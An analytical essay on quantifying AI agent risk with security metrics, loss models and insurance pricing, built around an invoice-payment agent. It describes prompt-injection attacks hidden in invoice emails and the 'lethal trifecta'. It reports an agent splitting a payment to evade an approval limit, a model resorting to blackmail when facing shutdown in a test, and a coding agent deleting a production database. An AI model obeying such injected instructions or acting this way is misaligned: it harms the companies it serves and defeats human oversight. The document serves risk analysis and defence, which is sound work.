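# Can the Risk of More Autonomous AI Agents Be Measured with Security Metrics, Loss Models and Insurance Prices?

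## What it means to quantify the risk of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited or no human approval of each step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), says that agents usually consist of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model its tools. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, customer records and payment systems, and let them work for longer without supervision. Each of these steps presumably adds some risk. Security managers and insurers already have methods for quantifying the risk of ordinary software and companies. These methods are natural to try on agents, but it is far from clear that they will work.

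Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order and drafts a payment. A clerk checks the draft and releases the money. After some months without problems, the company lets the agent release payments itself. The finance director asks for one number that describes the added risk.

The obvious candidate is an amount of money per year. Insurers and security analysts usually treat risk as a combination of how often losses happen and how large they are, and they multiply the two to get an expected annual loss:

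expected annual loss = loss event frequency × average loss magnitude

Loss event frequency is the expected number of loss-causing events in a year, and loss magnitude is the cost of one event. The added risk is the expected annual loss with the agent paying alone minus the expected annual loss with the clerk still approving payments, all else equal. The expected loss with the clerk is not zero, because invoice fraud long predates AI agents. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails whose sender posed as company chief executives and asked accounts payable staff for a payment of nearly $50,000. A clerk can fall for such an email with no agent involved. An agent might also catch some frauds that a tired clerk would miss, so the added risk could in principle be negative.

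Even a correct figure for expected loss doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. Ten losses of $5,000 every year and one loss of $500,000 every ten years both average $50,000 a year, but the first is a running cost and the second could close a small company. When rare, very large losses make up much of the total, which statisticians call a heavy tail, the average is a poor guide to any particular year. A range of possible annual losses, with their probabilities, would be more useful to the finance director.

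### Autonomy and authority

Letting the agent pay on its own may increase both its autonomy and its authority. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving its actions. Authority is what the agent may do: the data it can read, the systems it can change and the money it can spend. If the drafting agent already had the credentials for the bank's payment system, removing the clerk's click raises only its autonomy. If the company had to issue those credentials first, the agent's authority increased too.

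*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a November 2025 framework from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for choosing an agent's security controls, also distinguishes authority, which it calls "agency", from autonomy. It notes that an agent can have a lot of agency and little autonomy, or the reverse. It sorts agents into four scopes, which AWS illustrates with a meeting scheduler. In Scope 1, the scheduler only looks up free times. In Scope 2, it proposes a meeting and sends the invitation once a person approves. In Scope 3, it books without asking. In Scope 4, it starts by itself, for instance when it finds in a meeting summary that people agreed to meet on Friday. Agency and autonomy both rise with each scope, from none in Scope 1 to full in Scope 4, so the scopes have no obvious place for an agent that is high on one and low on the other.

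Huang (2025) makes this objection in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang's example is a fraud monitor that searches millions of transactions a day on its own initiative but can only flag them for human review. The monitor is highly autonomous and cannot change anything, though it could still leak a lot of customer data. Huang instead proposes a nine-cell grid that combines three types of access (read-only, write-only and read/write) with three degrees of independence. This is an improvement, but it puts an agent with a $500 payment limit in the same cell as one with a $5 million limit. Huang also judges the read-only monitor safer than an agent that can write with approval, while the article's scoring formula rates the monitor as riskier.

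The invoice agent could take any of these forms:

| | A person approves each action | The agent acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow authority | Looks up one invoice when a clerk asks | Searches all invoices overnight and flags duplicates, but cannot pay |
| Wide authority | Can pay any supplier, after a clerk's click | Pays any supplier by itself |

Other writers define autonomy in much the same way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as how far an agent's designers intend it to run without its user's involvement. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explicitly separates its autonomy scale from permission. On that scale, the invoice agent moves from level A2, where consequential actions wait for human approval, to A3, where the agent carries them out within set bounds. But scales that combine autonomy with permission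 remain common. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a higher level means both more independent action and a wider scope of impact. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025), memory, planning, tool use and independence all increase across five levels, and security risk increases with them. Capability is separate from both autonomy and permission, since a company can give a very capable agent almost no freedom. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the word only for how well an agent performs on benchmarks.

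Authority and autonomy affect different parts of the loss. A payment limit caps the size of any single wrong payment, while an approval step mostly affects how many wrong payments get through. If a clerk had been catching nine in ten, removing the clerk lets through ten times as many, with no change in the agent itself. Less supervision can also make a loss larger, since an unwatched agent can repeat one error for weeks before anybody notices. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, calls autonomy a "first-order rating variable" for insurers because it affects both the frequency and the severity of claims. However, Zhu's example compares a drafting tool under continuous supervision with the same model inside a payment system. This changes both autonomy and authority, so the comparison cannot show which of the two an insurer should charge for.

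An agent can also accumulate a lot of authority without anyone deciding to give it that much. Companies traditionally split ordering, approving and paying between different people, so that no employee can steal or make a serious mistake alone. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that if a company gives one agent access to email, procurement and payments, it may put all of these controls under a single identity.

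### How an agent comes to cause a loss

An outsider can hijack the agent, usually by prompt injection, which hides the attacker's instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. Invoices suit this attack because they come from outside and the agent has to read them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an example from the security company Barracuda in which hidden text in an invoice email instructed an AI assistant to add a fake urgent task to change a vendor's payment details. On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security, an email security company, observed a similar campaign with invoices of around $88,000. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the invisible text instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the invoice, unchanged, to an address that looked like part of the target's accounts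 payable process. When the company tried the message on several models, some never surfaced the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some identified the attack and advised reporting it. Neither article gives a figure for money lost. In the Barracuda example, an employee still had to send the wire, a safeguard that is lost when the agent pays by itself.

An agent can also make a mistake. In February 2026 a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde, which managed its own cryptocurrency tokens, meant to send 52,439 of them to a stranger who had asked for money online, but sent about 52,439,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* attributes the transfer to a coding error. The stranger's request prompted the transfer, but no attacker broke in.

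Researchers dispute how much mistakes matter. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce mistakes, and that severe harm is much more likely to come from misuse or from AI systems with the wrong aims. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the signatories report testing 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that agents often gave different results on identical tasks, and that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns severe harm, and a company can lose a lot of money to less serious errors. But the Princeton results give reason to doubt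 that testing has already solved the problem, at least for models of that period.

The remaining possibility is that the agent knowingly acts outside its instructions. NIST distinguishes attacks and deliberately planted backdoors from the risk that an uncompromised model will pursue misaligned objectives or engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to clear its backlog by Friday and to pay nothing above $5,000 without approval. The agent splits a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000. This is a knowing breach if its logs show that it considered the rule and worked around it, but a mistake if it misread the rule. The bank statement looks the same in both cases. Evidence for knowing breaches comes largely from tests. Zhu cites one by the AI developer Anthropic, in which a Claude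 4 model resorted to blackmail when it faced shutdown in a constructed scenario, and cautions that such evaluations are not a record of actual losses.

Real incidents can be hard to assign to a single cause. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, causing a 30-hour outage. Computing's headline, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, implies defiance, but a bad guess would have produced the same deletion. The cloud provider's system also made the damage worse by letting a single command delete the backups.

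A method built around attackers may miss everything except hijackings. It starts from the ways an outsider can get in. An agent that reads only trusted internal files offers very few of these, but it can still pay the same invoice twice. The number of hijackings depends on how many attackers try and how often they succeed, while mistakes increase with the number of invoices the agent processes. Knowing breaches probably depend on how often the agent's goal conflicts with its rules, which ordinary companies don't count. The Princeton University researchers similarly argue that existing cybersecurity frameworks deal with adversaries and do not fully cover unreliable behaviour.

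### The methods and the tests

Attack-surface metrics count the ways an attacker can reach and influence a system, often giving more weight to the dangerous ones. For the invoice agent, these would include the mailbox, the PDF attachments and every tool the agent can call. The resulting score is used to compare systems or versions of a system, and has no unit of money or time.

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, splits risk into loss event frequency and loss magnitude. It then splits frequency into how often something threatens the system and how likely the threat is to succeed. An analyst enters a range for each factor and runs a simulation, which produces a distribution of annual losses in money. The analyst can include errors as threats alongside attacks if someone can estimate how often they occur.

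A cyber insurance premium contains a market estimate of expected loss, because the insurer sets it to cover the claims it expects, plus expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. The insurer stands to lose money if that estimate is too low. The premium also reflects competition, coverage limits and exclusions, and many policies were written with network breaches in mind, whereas Zhu stresses that agents can cause large losses without a breach.

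There is some professional support for adapting methods of this kind. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among those who answered NIST that cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but need adaptation. That is agreement about principles, and it leaves open whether any particular number is right. Four tests get closer to that:

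- Ranking: do the deployments that the method scores as riskier go on to lose more?
- Frequency: does the predicted number of loss events per year match the number that occur?
- Severity: do the predicted sizes of losses match the actual ones, including the rare large ones?
- Change: when a company alters one feature of an agent's autonomy or authority, does the method predict how much the losses change?

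A method can pass one of these and fail the others. If every estimate is ten times too high, the ranking is still correct but the frequencies are wrong. The Princeton researchers separate two similar properties of agents' confidence in their own work. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on the tasks that succeed, and calibration is whether agents that report 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Severity is also difficult to measure because people may disagree about the size of a loss even after it has happened. Finance Magnates valued the tokens Lobstar Wilde transferred at roughly $250,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, put them at $441,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth.

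Only a back-test, which compares a method's past estimates with what later happened, can settle these questions. Expert approval and careful derivation are not enough, because experts may share the same wrong assumptions and two careful models with different inputs will give different answers. Zhu rightly observes that cyber insurers managed with scenarios and stress tests before they had much claims data. Those tools usefully helped insurers limit their exposure, but this does not show that the estimates were accurate.

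Back-tests need a lot of data when losses are rare. Suppose a method predicts one loss in ten years for the invoice agent, but the true rate is one in two years. If losses arrive independently, the probability of a first year without any is about 90% under the predicted rate and about 61% under the true rate, so a year without losses is very little evidence of which rate is right. Across 200 similar agents, the two rates imply about 20 and 100 losses a year, a difference that is easy to detect. But many of those agents may run on the same model and fail together, in which case they provide much less information than 200 independent agents would.

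The change test is harder still. Companies will tend to give autonomy first to the agents that have behaved well, so a simple comparison could show smaller losses from autonomous agents than from supervised ones. If a company replaces the underlying model in the same month that it removes the approval step, it can't tell which change affected losses. For the invoice agent, the clerk's record of rejected drafts is useful evidence. Each rejection is a payment that would have gone out without the clerk, so a year of them gives a reasonable forecast of future mistakes. The record is much less useful for forecasting hijackings, because attackers have more reason to target the agent once it can pay them directly.

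## Attack-surface metrics and what they have predicted in ordinary software

Security engineers have long advised companies to switch off software they don't need. An attacker can exploit a flaw only by reaching it, so a computer with fewer programs open to outsiders should be harder to break into, even if nobody knows where its flaws are. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, advised Windows users to install only the features they need, so that less code is open to future attack. Attack-surface metrics try to quantify this exposure by counting what remains open. Researchers have done much less testing than one might expect of whether systems with higher counts suffer more break-ins.

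### Counting the openings in Windows

Howard, who worked on Windows security at Microsoft, devised an early attack-surface metric, which Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003) refined in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They counted the features that attackers are likely to use, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in them. They argued that counting a program's bugs misses the ones nobody has found and treats a trivial bug like a dangerous one, while counting how often a product appears in security bulletins ignores how a particular machine is set up.

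Their list for Windows has 20 such features. Howard chose 17, and Pincus and Wing added three after noticing that he had left out scripting engines. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total, which is called the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. An open network socket adds 1.0. A named pipe, which programs use to exchange data, adds 0.8, because outsiders generally can't reach pipes over the internet. A background service adds 0.4, plus another 0.8 if it starts by default and another 0.9 if it runs as an administrator. The weights appear to be expert judgements, and the paper presents no attack data to support them.

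The results looked sensible. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3 by default and 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist. The score for Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. Howard and colleagues note that NT 4.0 machines with IIS had been at far greater risk from the Code Red and Nimda worms than those without it, and that machines set up according to the checklists had escaped Code Red.

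However, the machine with the higher score was safer in at least one case, the Code Red worm. A default Windows 2000 machine scored 342.2, lower than the 395.4 of a locked-down NT 4.0 machine. But Windows 2000 shipped with the IIS web server switched on, and the worms hit many users who didn't know they were running it. Code Red needed one particular opening, and a total over 20 kinds of opening is weak evidence of whether that one is closed.

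Howard and colleagues were wary of the total score. Two systems can get the same score but be open to quite different attacks, for example if one has ten openings of one type and none of another, and the second has the reverse. They preferred to compare systems one type of opening at a time. They also warned against comparing Windows with Linux, because the relevant features and the likely attackers differ. And they pointed out that a machine with a low score can become as insecure as any other once its owner turns features on.

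Microsoft's marketing left out these cautions. At the launch of Windows Server 2003, its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced that the product had "60 percent less attack surface area by default" than an earlier version of Windows NT. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, responded with "What?" His confusion was reasonable, because a 60% lower score does not imply 60% fewer break-ins, and nobody had shown how to convert one into the other.

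### Entry points, channels and data

Howard's list applied only to Windows. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues developed a more general method in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007). Its best-known version is in *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011). The method is still for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers.

An analyst first lists the program's entry points, the functions that receive data from outside, and exit points, the functions that send data out. Exit points matter because an attacker may only want to steal data. An entry point is direct if it takes input straight from a user or another program, and indirect if it receives that input from a direct entry point. The analyst then lists the channels through which outsiders connect, such as network sockets, and the untrusted data items, such as files that outsiders can change and the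 program later reads.

Some of these are obviously more dangerous than others. For each one, the analyst divides its damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, because an attacker who takes over a function running as administrator can do almost anything. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type of data. Effort depends on access rights: a function that anyone can call takes less effort to attack than one that requires a login. The attack surface is then three totals:

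(sum of damage ÷ effort over functions, the same sum over channels, the same sum over data items)

Suppose a company is choosing between two file servers.

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that anyone can call | 2, running as administrator | 4, running as an ordinary user |
| Functions that require a login | 10, running as administrator | 20, running as an ordinary user |
| Channels open to anyone | 1 | 2 |
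| Files that anyone can change | 0 | 2 |
| Files that logged-in users can change | 6 | 4 |

Suppose administrator privileges have a damage value of 5, ordinary privileges have a value of 2, and every channel and file has a value of 1. Suppose also that the effort is 1 where anyone has access and 4 where an attacker needs a login. The function total is 2 × 5/1 + 10 × 5/4 = 22.5 for server A and 4 × 2/1 + 20 × 2/4 = 18 for server B, even though B has twice as many functions. The channel totals are 1 for A and 2 for B. The file totals are 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 for A and 2 × 1/1 + 4 × 1/4 = 3 for B. The attack-surface measurements for functions, channels and files are therefore (22.5, 1, 1.5) for A and (18, 2, 3) for B.

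A is worse on functions and B is worse on channels and files, so the company has to decide which matters most before it can say which server is riskier. Keeping the totals separate at least avoids adding up unlike things, which was one of the complaints about the Windows score. The damage values are a further problem, because administrator privileges clearly deserve a higher number than ordinary ones, but it is hard to say how much higher. If the analyst had chosen 3 instead of 5 for administrator privileges, A's function total would be 13.5, and A would be better than B on all three totals.

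The argument for the metric is stronger when it compares one program before and after a change. If a new version keeps all of the old openings and adds another, an attacker can still do everything that was possible before, and perhaps more. The metric therefore gets the direction of the change in risk right, provided nothing else changes, but it does not measure the size. Removing the two functions that anyone can call would cut A's function total from 22.5 to 12.5, or by 44%. That removal would stop all break-ins if every attacker uses those functions, but almost none if attackers mostly log in with stolen passwords.

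Manadhata and Wing tested the metric in three studies they described as exploratory. They used Microsoft's security bulletins to check whether the ingredients of the ratio, such as privileges and access rights, helped to explain how severe Microsoft considered each vulnerability. They surveyed experienced Linux administrators on whether the choice of ingredients made sense. They also examined security patches for the Firefox browser and the ProFTPD file server, and found that most reduced the measured attack surface. These results are mildly encouraging. The bulletins and the survey show that the metric is consistent with what experts already believe, and the patches show that programmers often fix a flaw by closing or restricting an opening. But none of the studies back-tested the metric by checking whether programs with larger attack surfaces suffered more attacks.

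### Finding the exposed code from crashes

The formal metric also requires expert judgement and manual effort, as Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015) point out in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*. They add that Manadhata and Wing had left the measurement of indirect entry points for later. Theisen and colleagues used crash records instead. When a program crashes, the computer can save a stack trace, a list of the functions that were active at the time. If a user's action led to the crash, users can reach those functions, and perhaps attackers can too.

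They collected crash stack traces from Windows 8, excluding crashes caused by hardware faults, and marked every binary (a compiled program file) that appeared in at least one. The marked binaries made up 48.4% of all binaries and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a marked binary had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as an unmarked one.

Crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, involved a smaller share of binaries, 7.1%, which contained 40.6% of the vulnerabilities. Microsoft's security teams had also crashed Windows deliberately by sending it malformed input, a technique known as fuzzing. Those crashes involved 32 binaries, 0.9% of the total, which contained 14.9% of the vulnerabilities.

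The approach also worked on Firefox. Theisen, Murphy and Williams (2017), in *Risk-based attack surface approximation*, applied it to individual source files and found that 15.8% of files contained 73.6% of the vulnerabilities. When they repeatedly drew random samples of 10% of the crashes, they identified only 3% fewer vulnerabilities than with the full set.

This is a success at ranking, and better evidence than Manadhata and Wing had. I would still discount it somewhat because, as Theisen and colleagues partly acknowledge, they could only count vulnerabilities that somebody had found.

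Heavily used code crashes more often and also gets more attention from people looking for flaws, so crashes and known vulnerabilities would overlap to some extent even if exposure had no effect. The comparison also used already known vulnerabilities, so it was not a forecast.

Theisen and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried to predict which code was vulnerable. They trained a statistical model on code properties such as size, complexity and recent changes, first for all of Windows and then for only the marked part. Restricting the model raised the share of vulnerable binaries it found from 7% to 10%, and the share of vulnerable source files from 2% to 5%. Half of the binaries that the restricted model flagged were vulnerable.

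Crash records are also an awkward basis for measuring change in the attack surface. In *Advanced Metrics for Risk-Based Attack Surface Approximation*, Theisen and Williams studied nine million crashes each from Windows 8 and Windows 8.1 and found that the measured surface changes over time. Some of this presumably reflects changes in the software, but unchanged code can also enter the surface because users have started to crash it.

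### Forecasting breaches from outside a company

A vulnerability in a program may never cost anybody money. Security incidents at companies are closer to what the finance director in the invoice example cares about, and there is at least one proper forecast of them. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tried to predict which organisations would suffer an incident, using only what an outsider can observe about their networks.

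The researchers used 258 features. Five measured signs of poor management, such as the share of an organisation's websites without a certificate that browsers trust. Most of the others tracked how many of the organisation's internet addresses appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning, and how quickly these problems went away. The last was the organisation's size, measured in internet addresses. A blacklisted address is a sign that something has already gone wrong, and a bad certificate suggests carelessness more than it offers a way in, so much of this is not strictly attack surface.

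The study used more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014 as its outcome data. It trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones, which kept the model from learning from the future as it could have with a random split. At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those with no reported incident. It performed about as well when the forecast period grew from one month to a year.

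Most organisations have no reported incident in a given year, so a 10% false alarm rate produces far more false warnings than true ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 organisations will have an incident. The model flags 90 of them, along with 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of its warnings come true. If only one organisation in a thousand will have an incident, fewer than 1% do. The model still ranks organisations very well. In the first case, a flagged organisation is about 75 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one. But the model's scores can't be used as probabilities, because Liu and colleagues trained it on roughly equal numbers of victims and non-victims. In one test, about a tenth of the non-victims scored above 0.85, though they clearly did not have an 85% chance of a breach.

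The ranking may also reflect an organisation's size and public profile, not just its security. The victims were organisations with publicly reported incidents, while the non-victims came at random from 2.9 million blocks of internet addresses, many of which presumably belong to small and obscure organisations. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising large, well-known networks. Size was one of the features, and some of the blacklist features were raw counts, which grow with size. When hackers defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers had to label the entire network of its hosting company, Linode, as the victim, because they couldn't separate the city's addresses from those of other customers. They removed duplicate entries for such companies, but a host with thousands of customers is still more likely to be labelled a victim, because an incident at any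 one of them can be enough.

The paper's best-known examples are similarly ambiguous. With a threshold of 0.85, the model would have flagged eBay, Home Depot and Sony Pictures before their 2014 breaches, and narrowly missed Target, which scored 0.84. It would also have flagged a hosting service used by JPMorgan Chase, which the researchers count as a correct prediction of the bank's breach. Yet they say their method is not meant to predict politically motivated attacks such as the one on Sony. Sony's high score could reflect weak security or just the company's size.

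Commercial ratings now use similar scans, and insurers consult them when they price policies. One vendor, the security company Trend Micro, found in *Cyber Risk Structure* that differences in damage between organisations depended on how well they contained harmful activity, as well as on their exposure and the number of attacks they faced. Trend Micro combines its risk index with a score for detection and response, and describes the result as a tool for comparison and "not a predictive model".

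### Severity scores and observed attacks

Vulnerabilities provide a better test than companies, because there are many more of them and researchers can observe which ones attackers use. The usual scoring method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a fixed formula that rates each vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability with how much harm would result, much like the ratio in Manadhata and Wing's metric. Many companies fix everything above a certain score first.

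*Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014) tested the practice of fixing vulnerabilities because of their high CVSS scores. Just as 1950s research on smoking compared lung cancer patients with similar people who didn't have the disease, Allodi and Massacci compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that attackers had ignored. If CVSS measured the risk of exploitation, high scores should have been much more common in the exploited group. They concluded that fixing a vulnerability because of its high score was equivalent to picking one at random. Published proof-of-concept code was a significantly better guide, and an exploit on the black market was better still.

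CVSS measures severity and was never supposed to predict attacks, so criticism of how well it predicts them applies to companies that use it as a measure of risk rather than to the formula itself.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) makes the prediction directly. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability somewhere in the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which also maintains CVSS, publishes new estimates daily. The model learns from records of actual attacks, and its inputs include whether exploit code is publicly available. FIRST compared the two systems on 2023 data, using version 3 of EPSS:

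| Which vulnerabilities to fix | Share of all vulnerabilities | Share of exploited ones covered | Share of fixes that were for exploited ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | about 57% | about 82% | about 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | about 3% | about 63% | about 65% |

These figures imply that attackers exploited a little under 3% of all vulnerabilities in the period. A company that picked vulnerabilities at random would find exploited ones at that rate, compared with 4% using CVSS. CVSS therefore does slightly better here than Allodi and Massacci found. At this threshold, EPSS misses more of the exploited vulnerabilities than CVSS but requires about a twentieth of the work. FIRST released version 4 of EPSS in March 2025.

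EPSS does much better partly because it has better information. A CVSS base score describes the vulnerability, while published exploit code is evidence of what attackers can do. The method also matters. The experts who designed CVSS had to decide in advance how much each property should count, and the formula stays the same when attackers change their behavior. In a model trained on outcomes, the weights are based on what attackers have done, and developers can retrain the model when that changes. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their forecasts improved when they trained on 70% of the incidents instead of half. The model then caught 94% of victims in their main dataset, with the same false alarm rate.

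This approach needs many recorded outcomes. EPSS can draw on thousands of exploited vulnerabilities. For a new type of system with few recorded attacks, a fixed formula may be the only option, with no way to know whether its weights are any good. EPSS also forecasts attacks anywhere on the internet, not the probability that a particular company will be attacked, let alone that the attack will succeed.

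### Why better-defended companies can look less safe

Suppose an analyst compares 1,000 companies with strong security to 1,000 with weak security. Large companies attract more attackers and can afford better defences, so 900 of the strong group are large and 900 of the weak group are small. Strong security halves a company's annual chance of a breach, from 30% to 15% if the company is large and from 4% to 2% if it is small.

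The strong group has 900 × 15% + 100 × 2% = 137 breaches a year. The weak group has 100 × 30% + 900 × 4% = 66. Strong security therefore appears to double the risk in a simple comparison, although it halves the risk among companies of the same size. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, here company size, affects both of the things being compared.

Woods and Böhme, in *SoK* (2021), a review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, show that simple statistical relationships produce spurious results of this kind, in which more security appears to lead to more harm. They propose a causal model in which the real causes of harm are latent factors, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from indicators. For instance, a company's security budget and patching record both reflect its security, but neither is the same thing as it. They argue that the model is most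 useful for evaluating whether security measures work.

*The Drivers of Cyber Risk* found that financial companies face more cyber attacks than others but have lower average costs, which it attributes to their proportionately greater spending on IT security. An analyst who ranked industries only by number of attacks would have expected finance to have some of the highest losses.

Attack-surface metrics are especially prone to this problem. Large companies have more servers, software and employees with email accounts, so almost any count of openings will be higher for them. They also attract more attackers. If they have more breaches, the extra openings may be partly responsible, but we can't tell from the correlation how much they contribute. Breach counts also depend on detection, because a company with a good security team discovers intrusions that a careless one would miss. Liu and colleagues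 believe that organisations vastly under-report incidents as well. Some companies that look safe in such datasets have probably had breaches they didn't detect or disclose.

*A New Approach to Quantifying Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk* assembled data on vulnerabilities, attempted email attacks, precautions and breaches at just under 1,000 small and medium-sized British companies, and found meaningful correlations between breaches and the other variables. Having data on attempted attacks is a considerable advantage, since most studies have to guess at them. But each company was observed only once, so if companies with more precautions had more breaches, they may have bought the precautions after a breach.

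### How the metrics do on the four tests

| | Ranking | Frequency | Severity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows score and formal metric | Plausible for versions of one program, not shown against actual losses | No estimate | No estimate | Direction only |
| Crash-based approximation | Good for locating known vulnerabilities | No estimate | No estimate | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues' forecasts | Good, though partly confounded with size | Scores are not probabilities | No estimate | Not tested |
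| CVSS | Weak for exploitation | No estimate | Rates technical harm, not money | Not tested |
| EPSS | Good for exploitation | Gives probabilities for vulnerabilities, not for companies | No estimate | Not tested |

The severity column lists no monetary losses because the cost of a breach depends on what the company stores on the breached system and how fast it reacts. Two companies can run identical servers, one holding a lunch menu and the other a million medical records. Manadhata and Wing's damage potential describes how much control an attacker would gain over the computer, which is the same in both cases.

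The change test matters most to a company deciding whether to give a system one more permission, and counting is least convincing on this test. The risk that an opening adds depends on what is already open, but a sum treats it as fixed. A function that lets attackers take over a server may add very little risk if they can already do so through another equally easy function, but it could be responsible for every future break-in if the server had no way in before. To measure the difference, a company would have to open the function on randomly chosen servers and leave it closed on the rest, which none of the studies described here did.

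## Risk scores that count or multiply an agent's capabilities

A company determines much of its AI agent's attack surface by deciding which tools and permissions the agent gets. One approach is therefore to calculate the agent's risk from a list of what it can do. Researchers have counted the dangerous tools visible to an agent. An industry body, a software security foundation and a security company have each published a formula that turns features such as autonomy and permissions into a score. A company can calculate all of these measures before the agent has caused any loss, but there is very little evidence of how they relate to losses.

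### Counting visible tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, count the medium-risk and high-risk tools that an agent can call at each step of a task. They leave out low-risk tools, which only read or search. Medium-risk tools make changes that are easy to reverse, such as moving a file. High-risk tools do something irreversible, transfer money or have effects that outsiders can see. A weighted version gives 1 point to each medium-risk tool and 4 to each high-risk tool, so an agent that can edit a calendar, send email and make payments has a count of 3 and a weighted count of 9. Iyer and Babu chose 4 so that one high-risk action would outweigh two medium-risk ones, although 3 would have been enough. They did not base the choice on data about losses.

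They tested several ways of limiting the tools visible to an agent, using 182 simulated office tasks and a library of 100 tools. In the attacks, an email or file contained a prompt injection instructing the agent to send, share or delete something. To represent the worst case, the agent was a simple program that followed the injected instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible.

| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools per step | Weighted count | Successful attacks | Finished tasks |
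|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% | 100% |
| Those it could use at the current step | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% | 100% |
| Only those the task needs next | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% | 100% |
| Those the task needs next, if authorised | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with a smaller penalty for risky routes | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0% | 89% |

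Lower counts never came with more successful attacks, so the count ranks risk reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much the risk changes. The keyword filter removed 90% of the risky tools and stopped no attacks, while the attacks that remained all stopped when the count fell only from 0.20 to 0.18. Weighting by severity doesn't help, because an attack needs one particular tool, and a keyword filter presumably keeps the email tools visible during an email task, which is when an attacker wants them. The Windows score had the same problem with the Code Red worm.

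The smaller penalty gave the lowest count, but the agent failed 11% of tasks, or about 20 of the 182, because it headed for risky shortcuts it wasn't authorised to use and got stuck. With the standard penalty, it took a longer authorised route and completed every task, so it seems possible to withhold dangerous tools without losing much useful work.

However, Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, the attacks and the risk labels themselves. The 25% in the table is the share of attacked tasks that they designed with a dangerous shortcut. They repeated the last comparison with seven real models and got exactly 25% and 0% for each. Their software forced the model to pick a tool where the platform allowed this, so a model that saw only the dangerous tool could hardly refuse. The 0% also depends on attackers being unable to fake an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let attackers fake one, the success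 rate went back up to 25%.

### Dangerous combinations

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool can be harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others, which ratings of single tools don't capture. The best-known example is the "lethal trifecta", a term the programmer Simon Willison introduced in June 2025 for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

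Suppose the invoice agent can read confidential supplier contracts and send email to anyone. It reads only documents that employees wrote, so an outsider has no easy way to give it instructions. If it then starts reading incoming invoices, an attacker can send one with a hidden instruction to email out the contracts. A score that gives one point per capability rises by half, from 2 to 3, while the risk of this kind of theft rises from almost zero to a substantial level.

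As with openings in ordinary software, the risk that a tool adds depends on what is already there, so the whole increase shouldn't be blamed on the invoices. If the company had connected the invoices earlier and added email last, the whole increase would have appeared to come from email.

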